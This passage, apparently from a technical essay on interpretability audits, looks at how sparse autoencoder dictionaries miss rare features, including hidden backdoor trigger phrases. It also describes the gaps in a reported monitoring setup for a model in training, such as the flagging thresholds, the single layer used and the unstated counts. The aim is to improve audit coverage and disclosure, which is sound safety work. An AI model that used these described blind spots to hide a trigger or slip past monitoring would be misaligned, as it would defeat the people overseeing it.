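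Auditors can reduce this problem by using different ranking rules and prompts, but some features are easier to notice, so both auditors will tend to find the same ones and the estimate will still be too low. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences between bugs, between testers or both. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. Four copies of one AI agent would be a poor substitute for four people, because the copies would probably overlook many of the same features.

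False alarms push the estimate the other way, making it too high. If three of the second auditor's nine finds were false, the correct calculation would be $12 \times 6 / 6 = 12$, and no features would remain unseen. Feature splitting can have a similar effect, because two auditors may open different features for the same concept and record them as separate discoveries, so they should compare concepts or flaws rather than index numbers. They also need to read some of the same material, so a team that divides the whole list between its members cannot use the method.

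### What no reading order can reach

Sampling and second readers can reveal only features that are in the dictionary. An auditor could have read every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary and still found none for many London boroughs.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. They trained four kinds of SAE on them, each with the correct number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the best SAE recovered 43% of them and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The SAEs found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

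Real activations may have more structure for an SAE to use, so these percentages may not carry over to language models. But Korznikov and colleagues also found that readable pages are weak evidence of a good dictionary. On real models, SAEs with parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The features in a dictionary also depend on its random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data. Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features in one had a close match in the other, compared with 42% for a smaller model, Pythia 160M. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight, and many of these unmatched features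 were easy to interpret.

Capture-recapture can estimate the total number of features by treating two SAEs as two auditors. With 32,768 features each and a 42% overlap, the estimate is about 78,000. The other seven runs show that this is too low. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring, only about 1% of one SAE's features would be absent from all eight others, but 35% are. Some features recur almost every time and others almost never, so two runs cannot show how many rarely recurring features exist.

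Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make this instability look less serious. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found, using a somewhat looser matching rule, that a feature had a close match in another run about 75% of the time. Removing unstable features did little damage to the model's predictions. As a group, these features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so the SAEs often divided the same information differently.

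That is less reassuring for an auditor looking for a secret trigger phrase. The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, and 39% of their labels mentioned a specific fragment of text, compared with 11% for stable features. A trigger phrase is also a rare piece of text that has little effect on average predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues built steadier dictionaries by pooling several runs and keeping the features that recurred most, but an auditor who did this could discard the feature that represents the trigger. Keeping the unstable features as a separate stratum and sampling from them would be safer.

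More training data makes features more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is not evidence that another run would find the same features.

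Reconstruction scores can conceal a large gap. Delisle and Tan report that their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. Nearly all of that variance lay along the single dominant direction that massive activations create. Outside that direction, the SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share overall. Removing the direction before training cut this error by about a third.

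A larger dictionary may not recover what a smaller one missed. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same text as smaller ones. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error, so the error is not just noise. Probes don't need a dictionary, but they can only check for concerns the auditor already has.

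Even a feature in the dictionary may be inactive on the auditor's prompts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same GPT-2 features stayed active. The average rate at which rare features stayed active fell from 64.5% when the SAE kept the 32 largest values per token to 49.7% when it kept 128, although reconstruction improved. Features were most likely to drop out when their values had been barely large enough to keep. Running each prompt in several wordings would therefore give an auditor a more complete list of features.

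### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge an audit's coverage only if the report states what people read and how they chose it. The table compares the details such a report needs with Anthropic's description of how it monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training.

| Detail | Why it matters | What Anthropic's description states |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size and layer | Determines how many features nobody read | One layer, about two-thirds of the way through; no size |
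| Ranking rule | Determines what could reach a reader | Highest activation in a transcript, flagged at the 99th percentile |
| Prompts or transcripts | Inactive features cannot be flagged | Periodic samples from post-training; no number |
| Number flagged | Shows how selective the filter was | Not stated |
| Number read | Shows how much people checked | Not stated |
| Who read them | Affects how many relevant items they recognised | People reviewed the worst clusters; no number or expertise |
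| Result on planted targets | Estimates recall for the whole process | Not stated |

Without the counts, a reader cannot tell whether people read 20 transcripts or 20,000. Anthropic's later survey of Claude Opus 4.8 with natural language autoencoders came closer to what a reader needs by giving the approximate number of episodes, the number of tokens sampled from each, and the share that a classifier flagged.

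A report could also state how well its prompts represent the model's ordinary use. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measure something close to this. They collect the features that are among the strongest on one set of texts, then estimate the probability $\eta$ that a new text will have a strong feature outside that collection. They use it in a bound on the model's average prediction error:

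$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $R(M)$ is the model's error, and $R(h_G)$ is its error when it runs on SAE reconstructions that use only the collected features. $\epsilon$ is the average change in error that reconstruction causes, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible change. The bound does not show whether anyone can interpret the features. An auditor could report $\eta$ by itself, since a high value would mean that ordinary conversations often involve strong features that the audit prompts never activated.

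American courts have begun to require similar figures for document review, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues. In a 2024 case against Uber, a federal court in California required disclosure of recall and of the proportion of documents that were relevant, but did not set a minimum for either. AI developers could likewise publish their coverage figures before anyone agrees on how high recall should be.
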